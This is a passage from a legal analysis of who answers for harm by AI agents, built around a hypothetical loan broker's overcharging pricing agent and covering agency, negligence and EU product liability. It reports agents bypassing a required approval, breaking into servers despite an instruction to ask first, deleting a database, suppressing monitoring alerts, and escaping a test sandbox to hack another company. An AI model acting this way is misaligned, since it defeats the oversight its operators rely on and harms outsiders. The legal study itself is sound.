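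Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal the Munich judgment. Four days after that judgment, a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark and unfair competition case, reasoning that users understand such a summary to come from other websites and that Google provides only the technical framework. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions, finds Berlin's approach closer to how European internet law has traditionally treated intermediaries. Germany's highest civil court may settle the point, since a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to it in a related case.

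The Berlin reasoning would not help the broker much, because a borrower who receives a quote of 6.29% correctly thinks the broker is offering her a loan, not summarizing what other websites charge.

California's AB 316 reaches part of the same result by statute. It bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, so the broker could not blame its software. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault, including the developer's. The borrowers would still have to prove every part of their claim, because the law removes a defence without creating a new liability.

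### When the supplier is the agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the job applicants use agency law to try to hold the agent liable rather than the principal. They argue that Workday, the supplier between them and the employers, was the employers' agent. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

His argument works because of the wording of the employment statutes. The main US statute on job discrimination defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, so an agent can be directly liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let the agent claim continue, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). She found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting applicants to Workday. On the facts alleged, the software was "participating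 in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She did not have to decide whether software can be an agent, because the alleged agent is Workday the company.

Control is the weak point in this theory, because employers cannot inspect how Workday's software ranks people. Chang replies that a principal needs only the right to control, even if it never uses it, and that employers can switch features off, change the settings, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Any customer can end a contract, so that power is weak evidence that a supplier is its agent. The power to change the settings and overrule results during the work is better evidence, because under the Restatement a principal should be able to give instructions along the way.

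The case has moved forward without resolving this. In June 2026 Lin largely refused to dismiss the amended claims (Fellows, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, 2026), and claims under California law survived (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). In 2025 she had provisionally let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a group, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

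On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes the applicants want. It described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that each employer's recruiters decided whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday was an agent. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Lin has not yet ruled, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027.

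If Mobley wins, the result will not carry over directly to loans, because the federal credit statute's definition of a creditor does not mention agents. The definition does cover anyone who regularly arranges credit, which should include the broker but probably not a company that only supplies the broker's software.

### Whose agent is a broker that both sides rely on?

The borrowers might see the broker as working for them, while the lender sees it as a sales channel. Cohen described car dealers as agents of both sides in the economic sense. In law, an agent owes loyalty to its principal, so it may not act for both sides of a deal unless both agree, and it may not take a secret commission.

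Payment is evidence of whose agent an intermediary is, but it isn't conclusive. An intermediary can act for different sides at different stages. An insurance broker, for example, may be the customer's agent when it looks for a policy and the insurer's agent when it collects the premium. The loan broker might act for the borrower when it promises to find her a good rate, and for the lender when it gives her the lender's documents.

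Whose agent the broker was affects whom the borrowers can sue and how much they can recover. If the broker was their agent and hid its share of the markup, they could demand that share back without proving discrimination. On Cohen's usual split of 75%, the broker kept about $268,500 of the $358,000 in markup that the 500 group B borrowers paid. Group A could make the same claim. But the more clearly the broker worked for the borrowers, the harder it is to argue that it set the rate as the lender's agent.

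In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who took undisclosed commissions on car loans owed their customers no duty of loyalty, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer still recovered his dealer's commission from the lender under a separate rule against unfair credit relationships. A loan broker has no car to sell, so a borrower has more reason to believe the broker is acting for her, particularly if its AI agent tells her so.

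AI adds a further conflict. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that an AI agent follows instructions from the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the one that built the product and the user. Its example is an invented literary agency whose AI agent favours publishers that partner with the agency. The law can deal with that case because the agency is a company that owes the author loyalty and can be made to give up what it gained. The paper warns that such a company may use its terms of service to reduce that duty before the author complains.

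### Why make a careful principal pay?

The economic case for vicarious liability is that the principal chooses the agent, can control how it works and can usually pay when the agent can't. Suppose a $10,000 test would have revealed the gap in group B's rates in time to prevent it. The broker's share of the $81,000 is about $61,000. If the broker can keep that share, it is about $71,000 better off without the test, because it also saves the $10,000. If it has to repay the full $81,000, it loses about $20,000 by skipping the test, so paying for the test is cheaper.

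This works only if the broker expects the borrowers to discover the gap. With these figures, the test saves the broker money only if the chance of having to repay is above about 88%. The borrowers are much less likely than that to discover the gap, so liability for compensation alone may not give the broker enough reason to look for it.

Under vicarious liability, victims also do not have to prove what a careful company would have done, which helps when the company holds the evidence. However, a principal may have to pay for harm it could not have prevented.

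The main objection concerns principals that can't observe their agents. In *Meyer*, the Court cited a 1984 article by Alan Sykes, who argued that extending vicarious liability can weaken an agent's incentive to prevent harm. If the lender pays for whatever the broker does but never sees the broker's conversations with borrowers, the broker has less reason to be careful. The lender can reduce this problem by testing its whole portfolio, demanding the broker's records and making the broker reimburse it, but each costs money.

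The objection applies differently between the broker and its AI agent, because the software never pays for harm and so has no incentive that the broker's liability could weaken. The broker can read every conversation, though it may not be able to tell why the model quoted one borrower more than another. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that even a company that tries hard may be unable to make an AI agent reliable, and that liability may tempt other companies to delete logs or split their operations between companies. But a broker that can't make its agent safe can still stop using it, and having to pay for the harm gives it a reason to.

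### The loan chain

The five possible causes of the 6.29% rate lead to different answers, mainly because some may not involve a legal wrong. The table assumes that the broker took reasonable care.

| What happened | Does the broker answer? | Does the lender answer for the broker? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent charged more to borrowers who haggled less | Only if that way of pricing is unlawful | Only if it is unlawful and the broker was acting for the lender |
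| It counted questions as work | For its own instruction, if the result is unlawful | Unlikely, unless the lender approved the instruction |
| It steered trusting borrowers to the dearer offer | Probably, if it misled them or the broker owed them loyalty | Possibly, if the broker appeared to speak for the lender |
| It went above the broker's cap | Probably, if the quote was unlawful or misleading | Unlikely if the broker was an independent contractor |
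| It used an unsuitable sub-agent | Probably, if the quote was unlawful, since the broker presented it as its own | Unlikely, unless the lender had allowed the hand-off |

In the fourth row, the cap was the broker's own rule, and breaking it does not by itself wrong a borrower who never knew about it. The breach doesn't excuse the broker either, because quoting rates was the agent's job. If the agent falsely told the borrower that 6.29% was the lowest rate available, the broker should answer for that statement whether or not it had set a cap.

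In a claim against the broker, the difficult part is usually proving that a wrong was committed. Courts have several ways to attribute a quote to the company that used the software, and they have been unsympathetic to companies that blame a chatbot. The lender has a much better defence, because the broker is a business in its own right and may have been working for itself. If the broker has gone bankrupt, the borrowers may have to show that the lender was careless in choosing or supervising it.

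## Deciding whether a principal failed to choose, instruct or supervise its agent properly

A principal that is not liable for its agent's wrong may still be liable for its own carelessness. For example, a lender may not control how an independent broker works, but it may have been careless in choosing that broker or in ignoring complaints about it. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a principal is liable if its negligence in choosing, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent causes harm. Liability for carelessness also does not depend on the disputed question of whether software can legally be an agent, because a company must take reasonable care with its tools as well as its staff.

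The 500 group B borrowers therefore have another way to recover some or all of their $81,000, but to use it they have to show what the broker or the lender should have done differently.

### What the borrowers have to prove

Negligence is failing to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the loss was of a foreseeable kind.

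The borrowers would struggle to show that they were owed a duty of care. US courts seldom award damages in negligence for a purely financial loss unless the two sides had a special relationship or the claimant relied on careless information. Jake Moffatt won his Canadian case because he had relied on careless information from Air Canada's chatbot. A borrower would be in a similar position if the broker's agent had told her that 6.29% was the lowest rate available. If it had only quoted her a high rate, she might have to rely on a statute or her contract instead. Her negligence claim against the lender is even weaker, because the lender never spoke to her.

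To prove cause, the borrowers must show that proper care would have prevented their loss. Suppose the broker should have tested its loans once a year for a gap between groups, and a third of group B's loans would have closed before the results came in. The test could have protected only the other borrowers, about 333 of them, so skipping it caused about $54,000 of the $81,000 loss. If the mistake was instead in the broker's original instructions, it caused the whole loss.

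If a company argues that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, the usual answer is that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the way it comes about. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), which records discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, takes this position. A company running a trading agent may not expect it to steal from other people's accounts, but should expect that it could lose people money. Similarly, the broker could foresee that a pricing agent might overcharge, even if it never imagined that the agent would charge people for asking questions.

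*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further, arguing that published incidents have put companies on notice that agents exceed their instructions, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Some members of the Singapore group took a similar view. But if knowing that something might go wrong made every harm foreseeable, foreseeability would no longer limit liability. The group expected foreseeability to remain a problem unless the claimant could point to a defined type of harm.

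### From choosing an agent to correcting it

The supervision duty covers choosing an agent, limiting its authority, instructing it, watching its results and correcting it. The evidence of failure differs at each stage. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the precautions in some detail.

A careful broker would check that an agent can do the job before letting it quote to customers. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its tasks accurately, follows company policy and copes with errors. Because an agent's behaviour varies, companies should repeat the tests, and they should test agents together if the agents will work together. A missing or unsuitable test is evidence of a careless choice. For example, the broker might have tested the agent only on the supplier's sample applications, and never on the sort of haggling its customers do. The lender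 chooses as well, so it would look careless if it never asked how the broker set its prices.

The next stage is to limit what the agent can do. IMDA advises giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and says a user should not be able to give an agent more authority than the user has. An investigator can look for a failure by comparing the agent's permissions with its task. PocketOS, for example, left a token where an agent doing routine work could find it, and the token could be used to delete PocketOS's live database. In the loan chain, if the agent went above the broker's cap, an investigator would ask whether the broker had only written the cap into the agent's instructions or had also used ordinary software to reject any quote above it.

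Careless instructions are often the easiest failure to prove, because they leave a written record. The broker might have told the agent to earn as much as possible from each loan without saying which methods were off limits. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence in the instructions led many of the agents to cheat.

A good instruction may still not be enough. In an invented case the Singapore group discussed, Alice tells her AI assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive, then asks it to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service holding her details is down, so the assistant breaks into the company's servers. Its written reasoning shows it would normally have asked her, but it expected her to be asleep and the class to fill up. IMDA also reports a real case in which a coding agent found a way around a required approval because the head of engineering was off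 work in another time zone.

The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She had given a sensible instruction, and constant monitoring would have defeated the purpose of having an assistant. A court would probably expect more from a broker, which uses its agent for profit and can pay for technical help.

A principal that supervises its agent properly checks the agent's results as well as its permissions. IMDA recommends keeping logs and setting alerts for unusual behaviour, such as repeated attempts to use a tool. It also suggests requiring a person to approve unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Unread alerts are evidence of a failure to supervise, and so are approvals that an employee gave a second after each request arrived. A broker that recorded every rate but never compared them had the information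 it needed to supervise its agent.

Once a company knows about a problem, it has to correct it. The main evidence is the dates on which the company found out and acted. If the broker makes the 500 group B loans evenly over a year, each month's delay adds about $6,750 to the eventual loss. Ally's settlement set out the duty to correct in detail, requiring the lender to correct or drop dealers whose loans showed a gap. A claim against the lender in the loan chain is also most plausible under this duty, because a lender that saw the gap in its portfolio and kept buying the broker's loans can hardly say that it had no reason to look into them.

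### When skipping a test is careless

Reasonable care does not require every possible precaution. US lawyers often explain the limit with *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

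B < P × L

Few precautions prevent the whole loss, so the right-hand side should include only the part the precaution would prevent. Suppose the broker's yearly test costs $10,000 and would prevent two thirds of a possible $81,000 loss, or $54,000.

| Chance of the loss | Expected loss the test prevents | Cost of the test | Is it careless to skip the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $16,200 | $10,000 | Yes |
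| 15% | $8,100 | $10,000 | No |

Skipping the test is careless only if the chance of harm is above about 18.5%. At 15%, the whole expected loss is $12,150, which is more than the test costs, so somebody who assumed that the test was perfect would wrongly call the broker careless. The test would miss some problems, and allowing for those brings the loss it would prevent below its cost.

The chance of the loss is the least certain number in this calculation, because nobody has good statistics on how often loan agents overcharge one group. A borrower's expert could defend 30% and the broker's expert 15%. The court should also use the chance as it appeared before the loss, which is difficult once everyone knows the loss happened. Evidence that the broker had received complaints or read about similar failures would justify a higher figure.

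A broker that reasonably skips the $10,000 test may still be careless for skipping a cheaper one. If a $1,000 check would prevent a fifth of the loss, and the loss has a 15% chance of occurring, the check saves $2,430 in expectation, so the broker should run it. Morla and colleagues' tests with changed names showed that cheap checks are realistic for software, although a small test could miss group B's gap.

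Whether skipping a test is careless also depends on the size of the business. Suppose ten small brokers each lend to 50 group B borrowers. The possible loss at each is $8,100, so a $10,000 test would not be worth its cost even if the overcharge were certain. None of the ten would be careless to skip it, yet together they could cause the same $81,000 loss. If the lender could test all their loans at once for $10,000, the test would be worthwhile at a 30% chance of an overcharge. This supports giving the lender a duty to test, but the borrowers would still need a legal basis for that duty.

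The calculation also leaves out things that matter to courts. Negligence law looks at the claimant's loss, so the $81,000 counts even though the broker and the lender receive it. It would be odd to let a company count its own overcharging as a benefit. Some conduct, such as intentional discrimination, is unlawful however much it would cost a broker to prevent. Juries usually decide what a reasonable person would have done without doing arithmetic. They may look at what other companies do, although a whole industry can be careless.

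### What authorities expect of companies

Singapore's guidance is the most specific to AI agents. According to Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026), the regulator updated version 1.5 of its January 2026 framework on 5 June. That version covers multi-agent systems, third-party agents and people's tendency to trust automation too much. Baker McKenzie notes that it also adds case studies from companies. The framework is guidance, so ignoring it does not by itself make a company liable. A claimant could still cite it as evidence of what a careful company does, particularly against a company that said it followed the framework.

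The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement in July 2026 on how English law applies to AI harms. Solicitors Journal notes that the statement is non-binding and covers AI generally, not agents specifically. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that the Taskforce concluded that ordinary negligence law can deal with these harms and that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.

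The Taskforce's earlier draft was more concrete about choosing and overseeing an AI system. CMS's *UKJT consultation* summarises it as saying that a professional who fails to investigate a system properly before using it is likely to be in breach of duty. Telling the client about the AI does not excuse choosing it badly or failing to oversee it. A professional can also be careless for not using AI if a reasonable colleague would have. The Taskforce also accepted in the draft that the loss usually stays with the victim if nobody was careless or had promised a result. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce's position stayed largely the same in the final version.

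The European Union's AI Act turns some of these expectations into legal duties for deployers of high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

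The Act does not name AI agents as a category, though Solicitors Journal predicts that some will count as high-risk. An agent that judged borrowers' creditworthiness in Europe probably would, but the broker's agent might not, because it only adds a markup after the lender has assessed the credit risk. A narrow definition of high-risk could therefore miss the stage at which group B's extra cost arises.

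In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used its power over unfair practices to enforce something close to a duty to supervise. In December 2023 it alleged that Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters without taking reasonable steps to protect innocent customers. The alleged failures included not checking the system's accuracy before use, training staff poorly and not tracking false matches. Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Although the case ended in a settlement, it shows that the Commission may fault the company that uses a system even when outside suppliers provided it.

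Andrew Ferguson, the Commission's chairman in 2026, has also been sceptical of companies that blame runaway AI. He claimed that audit trails contradicted them, which suggests that the Commission would begin by examining the company's instructions and records. But a chairman's remark does not create a legal duty, and this one does not address a case like Alice's, in which the agent disregards a sensible instruction.

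Financial regulators tend to hold senior managers accountable. Solicitors Journal quotes the Hong Kong Monetary Authority as telling banks that their boards and senior managers "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". That statement concerns a bank's accountability to its regulator, and a customer who wants compensation would still have to prove a legal claim.

### How delegation changes conduct and blame

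Experiments suggest that people behave worse when they act through a machine, which is a reason to examine a principal's instructions closely. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do it, and controlled it by writing explicit rules, choosing the examples it learned from, or setting how far it should put profit ahead of honesty.

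According to Scientific American, about 5% of people were dishonest when they reported the numbers themselves, compared with 88% when they only set the machine a goal. An earlier version of the study, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that people asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine exactly what to do. This was true whether or not they had chosen to delegate.

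A die-roll game for small sums differs greatly from a loan business, and moving a setting towards profit is easier than writing a dishonest instruction. But the broker can do something similar to moving that setting by telling its agent to maximise income without saying how. Under negligence law, it would be enough for the borrowers to show that a reasonable broker would have seen the risk in such an instruction and guarded against it, without proving that the broker wanted its customers misled.

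Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding a task-specific prohibition reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. Newer models may refuse more often than the older ones tested. Still, a broker that replaces its staff with an AI agent may lose a safeguard it never had to set up, which is its employees' reluctance to cheat customers.

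An earlier experiment with human intermediaries, published by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher in 2012, examined who gets the blame in groups of four people. One person could choose a fair split, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 points each for himself and a second person and 1 point each for the other two. He could also leave the choice to the second person. Afterwards, one of the two people who stood to lose could pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the second person made the unfair choice, most of the punishment fell on that person, and much less on the one who had delegated. People also delegated more often when they could be punished.

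Delegating can reduce punishment even if the intermediary has no real power to prevent the harm. In experiments Lucas Coffman published in 2011, outside observers punished people for keeping money from a poorer player, but punished them less when there was an intermediary, even a completely passive one. Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman later let the intermediary choose only between two unfair outcomes. People who delegated still received less punishment than those who chose an unfair outcome directly, and the intermediaries received more. Intermediaries who could only start a random draw did not receive this extra punishment.

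These were laboratory games with human intermediaries, so they do not establish how people would divide blame between a broker and its software. People might see an AI agent as making choices, like the intermediary with two options, or as more like the random draw. If they blame the agent, the effect is worse than if they blame a person, because the agent has nothing to lose and the blame deters nobody. The supervision duty counters this by making a court examine the principal's own decisions, including the decision to delegate.

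### Supervising an agent that works faster than people

No one can read thousands of conversations as they happen, so a company might object that a duty to supervise AI agents is impossible to meet. IMDA accepts much of this objection and describes continuous human oversight of every agent's work as impractical at scale in its framework. Requiring approval for each action does not solve the problem either, because people who approve hundreds of requests become tired of alerts and start to trust a system that has usually been right.

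A company can supervise an agent without reviewing every case. Software can block actions the agent should never take, people can approve the few that are serious or hard to reverse, and the company can check a sample of the rest. The Singapore lawyers discussed a similar graduated scheme. A broker could have software reject any quote above its cap, require an employee's approval for unusual loans, and review a random sample of ordinary conversations each month.

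A fairly small sample can reveal a common fault. If an agent misleads a share p of borrowers, the chance of finding at least one case among n randomly chosen conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent misleads 1% of borrowers, a sample of 300 conversations has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. But if the fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a poor safeguard against rare disasters, such as the deletion of a database, so a company needs firm limits to prevent them.

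Reading a sample would not reveal group B's overcharge either if the agent stayed within the broker's limits, because a quote of 6.29% would look ordinary on its own. The broker would have to compare rates across all its loans, which a computer can do quickly. The agent's speed makes its work harder for a person to review, but it also produces the large, consistent records that make statistical checks possible.

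This reply assumes that the limits and monitoring work. An agent might get around a limit, as the coding agent did, or interfere with the system that monitors it. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the controls where the agent cannot change them. It can also introduce the agent gradually, starting with trained users or low-risk tasks, as IMDA recommends. The company chose how much freedom to give the agent and how fast to let it work, so it cannot fairly claim that the agent's speed was outside its control. If no affordable check would make an agent reasonably safe for a task, using it for that task may itself be careless.

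Some harm will happen even when everyone takes reasonable care, and the Singapore group thought this could be true in Alice's case. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care cannot remove the risk that agents pose to outsiders. It is inadequate for compensating every victim, because someone harmed by a careful company cannot recover under this duty and would need a form of liability without fault. Negligence is better at rewarding precautions, because a company that tests and limits its agent is in a stronger position than one that does not.

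### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit over a much larger incident may show how a US court treats the supervision of AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own agents in an environment it had meant to keep isolated. The agents got out and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he challenges.

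The state's allegations concern several parts of the duty to supervise. Bonta says OpenAI developed and tested models that ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. If he can prove that OpenAI knew this before July, he will have a strong argument that it should have placed tighter limits on the agents and watched them more closely. He also relies on OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The report is evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had weaknesses, but it does not establish what the company knew in July.

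Attorneys general from other states have made similar criticisms, and see the incident as a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If OpenAI did withhold records, a court would find it harder to judge how carefully the company had acted.

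OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also points to steps it has taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. The first point has some merit, because it is hard to call a company careless for failing to solve a problem that nobody has solved. But a company that knows of an unsolved problem also has reason to set tighter limits during testing. The later safeguards may show that better protection was possible, although California's rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using later precautions to prove earlier negligence.

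The case might end without a ruling on reasonable care. Bonta's main claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, and his claim about misleading statements depends on what OpenAI told people. OpenAI also built and ran the agents itself, so the court will not have to separate a developer's duties from a deployer's. In the loan chain, different companies have those roles, and the broker could argue that it supervised its agent as well as anyone could with the model it had bought.

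## Deciding whether the developer or another supplier answers

The broker may argue that it supervised its AI agent properly and that the fault lay in the model it had bought, or it may have gone bankrupt. In either case, the 500 group B borrowers would want to recover their $81,000 from a company further up the chain, such as the model's developer or the supplier of a sub-agent. The borrowers have no contract with these companies and have probably never heard of them.

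### Suing a maker without a contract

Product liability law deals with this situation. Until the early 20th century, a person hurt by a product could usually sue its maker only if the two had a contract. New York's highest court abandoned that rule in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson was injured when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. The court held Buick liable for failing to inspect the wheel, because Buick knew the dealer would resell the car for someone else to drive. In 1963 California's Supreme Court went further and made manufacturers liable for defective products even if they had been careful. Most other states followed.

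A victim today can claim against any link in the supply chain, as Gabison and Xian explain, if the product had one of three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a fault in one item that departs from its design. It is rare in software, because every copy of a model is normally identical.
- A design defect affects every copy. Many US courts require the victim to show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design.
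- A warning defect is a missing instruction or caution that would have made the product reasonably safe.

Tests that compare models could help prove a design defect. In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, five of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight no more than half the time. If the broker's agent steered trusting borrowers to more expensive loans because its instructions mentioned a commission, models like those five would be evidence that a safer design was possible. The developer could reply that those models were worse at other things. To prove a warning defect, the borrowers might show that the developer knew, but never told the broker, that its model sometimes ignored numerical limits.

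The group B borrowers face a more basic obstacle because their losses are only financial. US product liability generally compensates people for injuries and for damage to property other than the product itself. Courts leave purely financial losses mostly to contract law, and the borrowers have no contract with the developer.

### Whether US courts treat AI as a product

Strict liability applies to products, so AI suppliers often argue that they provide a service or information instead. That argument succeeded in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020). New Jersey used a scoring tool to help decide which defendants to release before trial, and a man released under that system allegedly committed a murder. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product under state law, partly because it provided information and recommendations.

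The court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* reached the opposite conclusion. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She alleged defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed the product liability claim to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that the claim concerned its design, not the ideas expressed in its conversations. A federal judge in California had taken a similar approach to social media in 2023, examining the platforms feature by feature. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia* as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products.

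Conway also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker. Garcia alleged that Google had substantially helped integrate its models into the app. A developer that only sold access to a model would have a better defence than one that helped build the product around it. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed this reasoning.

A pricing agent falls between these cases. A quote of 6.29% is information, like the score in *Rodgers*, but how the agent produces its quotes is a matter of design. A court that called the agent a product would still have to decide whether to compensate a financial loss.

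### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law now settles the first of those questions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring one under the new rules, according to Jones Day (2026).

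The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. Its preamble adds that this includes software people use over the internet, and that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, however, so Europe may have its own disputes about where a system's design ends and its content begins. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in that software.

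A victim can sue several companies:

- The manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including components that it integrated or allowed others to integrate. A company that puts its own brand on a product and presents itself as the maker counts as a manufacturer, and so does one that develops a product for its own use.
- The maker of a defective component is also liable, unless the defect is due to the finished product's design or the manufacturer's instructions.
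- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that handles storage and dispatch may be liable.
- A distributor is liable if the victim cannot identify any of these companies in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same can apply to an online marketplace.

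In the loan chain, the developer would probably be a component maker. The broker might be a manufacturer if it built the agent for its own use, though it is unclear how much configuration counts as developing a product. The developer's best defence would be that the broker's instructions caused the problem.

### Getting the evidence and proving the defect

The directive also helps victims who cannot inspect the software. Suppose an AI agent managing a home turns on a heater and starts a fire. The owner must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

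The court presumes that the agent was defective if the supplier refuses, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the fire. Once the owner has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the fire if that kind of defect typically causes such fires.

If the technology is so complex that the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving her case, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, depending on which she shows to be likely. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

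A supplier cannot use a contract term to limit its liability to the victim. It also cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after the sale if the defect was caused by a software update under its control or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers are likely to rely on that defence when a model does something unexpected, but it will be hard to use for behaviour that researchers have already described.

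### Why an overcharged borrower cannot use it

The directive would not help a group B borrower if the loan chain were in Europe. It covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that a person does not use for work. Its preamble excludes "pure economic loss" and discrimination as grounds for a claim. The borrower's $162 loss is purely financial, and her complaint is about discrimination. She would also struggle to show a defect, because the test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and an unfair price is not obviously a matter of safety.

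Many losses caused by intermediary agents would fall outside the directive for similar reasons. Each loss in the table is assumed to have happened in the EU under the new rules.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's extra interest | No | Purely financial |
| Sebastian Heyneman's payment to attend Davos | No | Purely financial |
| PocketOS's deleted database | No | The victim was a company, and it used the data for business |
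| A person's family photos, deleted by an agent | Yes, if a defect caused it | Personal data, though there may be no loss if she has a backup |
| A patient's illness from medicine that an agent shipped unrefrigerated | Possibly | Personal injury, but the patient must link it to a defect in the software |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers on 13 October that they would bear any losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent. The directive would not shift such a loss to the agent's supplier, but it leaves other national laws in place, so a European borrower could still sue under contract, consumer or discrimination law.

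### Which countries are ready

By September 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

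A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another, so if a country misses the deadline, a victim there would generally have to rely on the old rules until the new law is passed. Courts must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive is meant to prevent countries from setting stricter or looser rules. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, an exception the directive allows. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficulties in proving a defect. Lanphear and colleagues think this may make the presumptions easier to obtain and encourage victims to sue there, but courts may find that the change conflicts with the directive.

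### The proposal the EU withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal that the European Commission made in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have been more useful to the borrowers. In claims based on fault, it would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to link the fault to an AI system's output. According to EUbusiness, people or companies could have claimed against anyone whose fault influenced the system, for any damage that national law recognises, including damage from discrimination. A group B borrower could have used it against a careless broker or developer, though she would still have had to show fault.

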